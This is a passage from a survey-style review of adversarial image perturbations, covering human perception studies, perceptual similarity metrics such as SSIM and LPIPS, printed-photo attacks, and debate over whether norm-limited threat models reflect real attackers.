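Sharif and colleagues tested 399 people on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each person saw one of three kinds of picture: unaltered ones, adversarial examples not designed to mislead people, or pictures altered by a similar amount to mislead both people and the network. For the l2 and l-infinity tests, they steered the attack towards high or low visual similarity to the original. For l0, they edited the misleading digits by hand. The table gives people's average accuracy:

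| Limit | Dataset | Unaltered | Adversarial | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two pictures at the same distance from the original can therefore look very different to people. But the study's l2 limit was 12 times today's usual CIFAR-10 budget, and its l-infinity limit was about three times the usual one, so the study doesn't show that labels change at the usual budgets.

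More recent work suggests that small-norm perturbations sometimes change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an l-infinity attack at 8/255 that changed an image of a house into one that both the model and most viewers called a road. It reports that successful attacks on this model "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways, but that phrase is too vague to give a rate.

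In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Three people then classified those 2,629 images, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid, which is 28% of the network's errors and 7% of all the images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Three people are too few to support such a precise figure, but the result suggests that a model could get a perfect score on this test only by giving some images labels that people no longer accept.

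Whether a small perturbation changes what people see probably depends partly on how robust the attacked network is. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made against ordinary networks hardly affected what people saw, while those made against robust networks strongly changed it. As networks become more robust, more of the remaining successful attacks may also change a person's answer.

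### Small perturbations that bias people's choices

Perturbations too small to change a picture's correct label can still influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made dense perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, using an extra layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The l-infinity limit was 32/255, large enough for the change to be noticeable.

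As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes almost all its effect on networks. In the cat-and-dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the control pictures. In another test, the picture belonged to neither of the classes people could choose, and they chose the class that the attack aimed at more often than chance. The perturbation therefore did more than make pictures harder to see.

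In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and reduced the budgets to between 2/255 and 16/255. In their most careful experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", for example. In some blocks they had to choose the more cat-like copy and in others the more truck-like one, so a general preference for the sharper copy couldn't produce the right answer to both questions.

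At 2/255, people chose the copy that the attack predicted 52% of the time (chance is 50%). A network that the attack had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all four budgets, people's average bias was about 5 to 7 percentage points. When they classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16/255. Perturbations at these budgets therefore usually don't change the label people give a picture, but they still have some effect on people.

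Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a network's label for an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Many of the images were synthetic or had obvious changes, so the dispute bears only indirectly on faint noise.

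### Dense haze and isolated pixels

The best evidence on sparse changes concerns whether people can still recognise the picture. In the MNIST study by Sharif and colleagues, the sparse attack JSMA changed about 38 pixels on average, and people read 97% of the digits correctly. When a person changed about 35 pixels with an image editor, people read only 3% correctly. Scattered dots leave a digit readable, but the same number of pixels can change how it reads by completing or erasing a stroke.

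Modas and colleagues describe their sparsest perturbations as imperceptible or negligible, and say the noise can become quite visible as the number of changed pixels grows. They based these descriptions on their own judgement of example pictures.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested whether people notice dense noise by showing them 25 unaltered pictures and 25 perturbed by M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models. Viewers flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Random guessing would flag half, so these rates are hard to interpret without the share of unaltered pictures that viewers also flagged.

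A second test compared four dense attacks at 16/255. Viewers flagged 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. According to the description, each viewer saw ten pictures from each attack, so all 40 were perturbed. Viewers were told that half were and had to pick 20, which forces the average to 50%. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would detect them. The ranking still shows that pictures with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility.

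None of these studies showed viewers a dense and a sparse change to the same photograph, so we can't tell from them which is easier to see. Visibility also depends on where the change falls. Elsayed and colleagues note, for example, that a small change can stand out more in a dark region.

### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected viewers' ratings of adversarial images and concluded that the usual norms don't track human judgement. They then tested 15 other measures as possible replacements.

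One common alternative to a norm is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) used SSIM instead of a norm. Its attack broke adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and its images looked better than those from an elastic-net attack.

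However, SSIM can be low for pictures that look alike and high for pictures of different things. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a noisy copy of it.

Another alternative, LPIPS, runs both pictures through a neural network, normalises the activations in each layer and measures how far apart they are. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) allows an attack to make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance below ε. But LPIPS, like other neural networks, is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often reverse which of two pictures is rated closer to a third by such measures.

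A perfect measure of distance between pictures may be unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, we could classify any new picture perfectly by comparing it with labelled examples. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Recent work uses these measures more cautiously. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, reports both for its l-infinity perturbations:

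| Budget | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Its creators don't call even the smallest changes imperceptible, because neither measure establishes what people can see. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected over 30,000 ratings of images from attacks without a norm limit. Researchers had described many of these attacks as imperceptible, but people could easily tell the images from real photographs. Combining norm limits with perceptual measures may work better. Duhme and colleagues describe a recent framework, DAASH, that adds the perceptual measures SSIM and LPIPS to several norm-limited attacks and produces less visible perturbations.

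### Adversarial images through a camera

A perturbation that people can't see may also be too fine for a camera to record. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3. They used 102 random images for each attack and budget. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly after this process:

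| Budget | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterated, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. At 16/255, the network's accuracy on the digital files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under the basic iterative method and 1.0% under the least-likely-class attack. On the photos, it was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, respectively.

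Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer perturbations that iterated attacks produce, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. This explanation fits separate tests in which adjusting brightness or contrast destroyed few adversarial images, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of those from iterated attacks. At 16/255, choosing images that the network had misclassified with high confidence raised the basic iterative method's destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%, but lowered FGSM's from 12.5% to 5.1%.

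But an attack can account for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations. When the attacks instead computed the loss from the network's predictions after printing and photography, they often reduced accuracy to zero but did poorly on the digital files.

### Do real attackers need a small norm?

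In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for but did not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would need to make an input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

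Their own attack on the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had no norm limit and changed only the background around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits also worked, after a median of six queries. They add that an attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the model makes a mistake, which is easier when a defence has lowered accuracy on such pictures.

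The usual reply is that the norm ball is a minimal test, not a description of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems, but say that the best solutions had not done so. Many defences were later broken, which shows that evaluation was also harder than intended.

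Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with parts of the criticism. He argues that small perturbations can reveal basic faults in networks, and that it matters more how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error than how much of the input space the error occupies. He also suggests considering how often attackers appear when judging a defence. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

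The reply is a better argument for using the norm ball to find faults than for using it to measure security. If people still give a picture its original label, a model that changes its answer is wrong, whether or not any attacker would use that picture. But passing the test shows only that a model resists changes within the ball, and a real attacker can rotate the picture, change its background or use a different picture.
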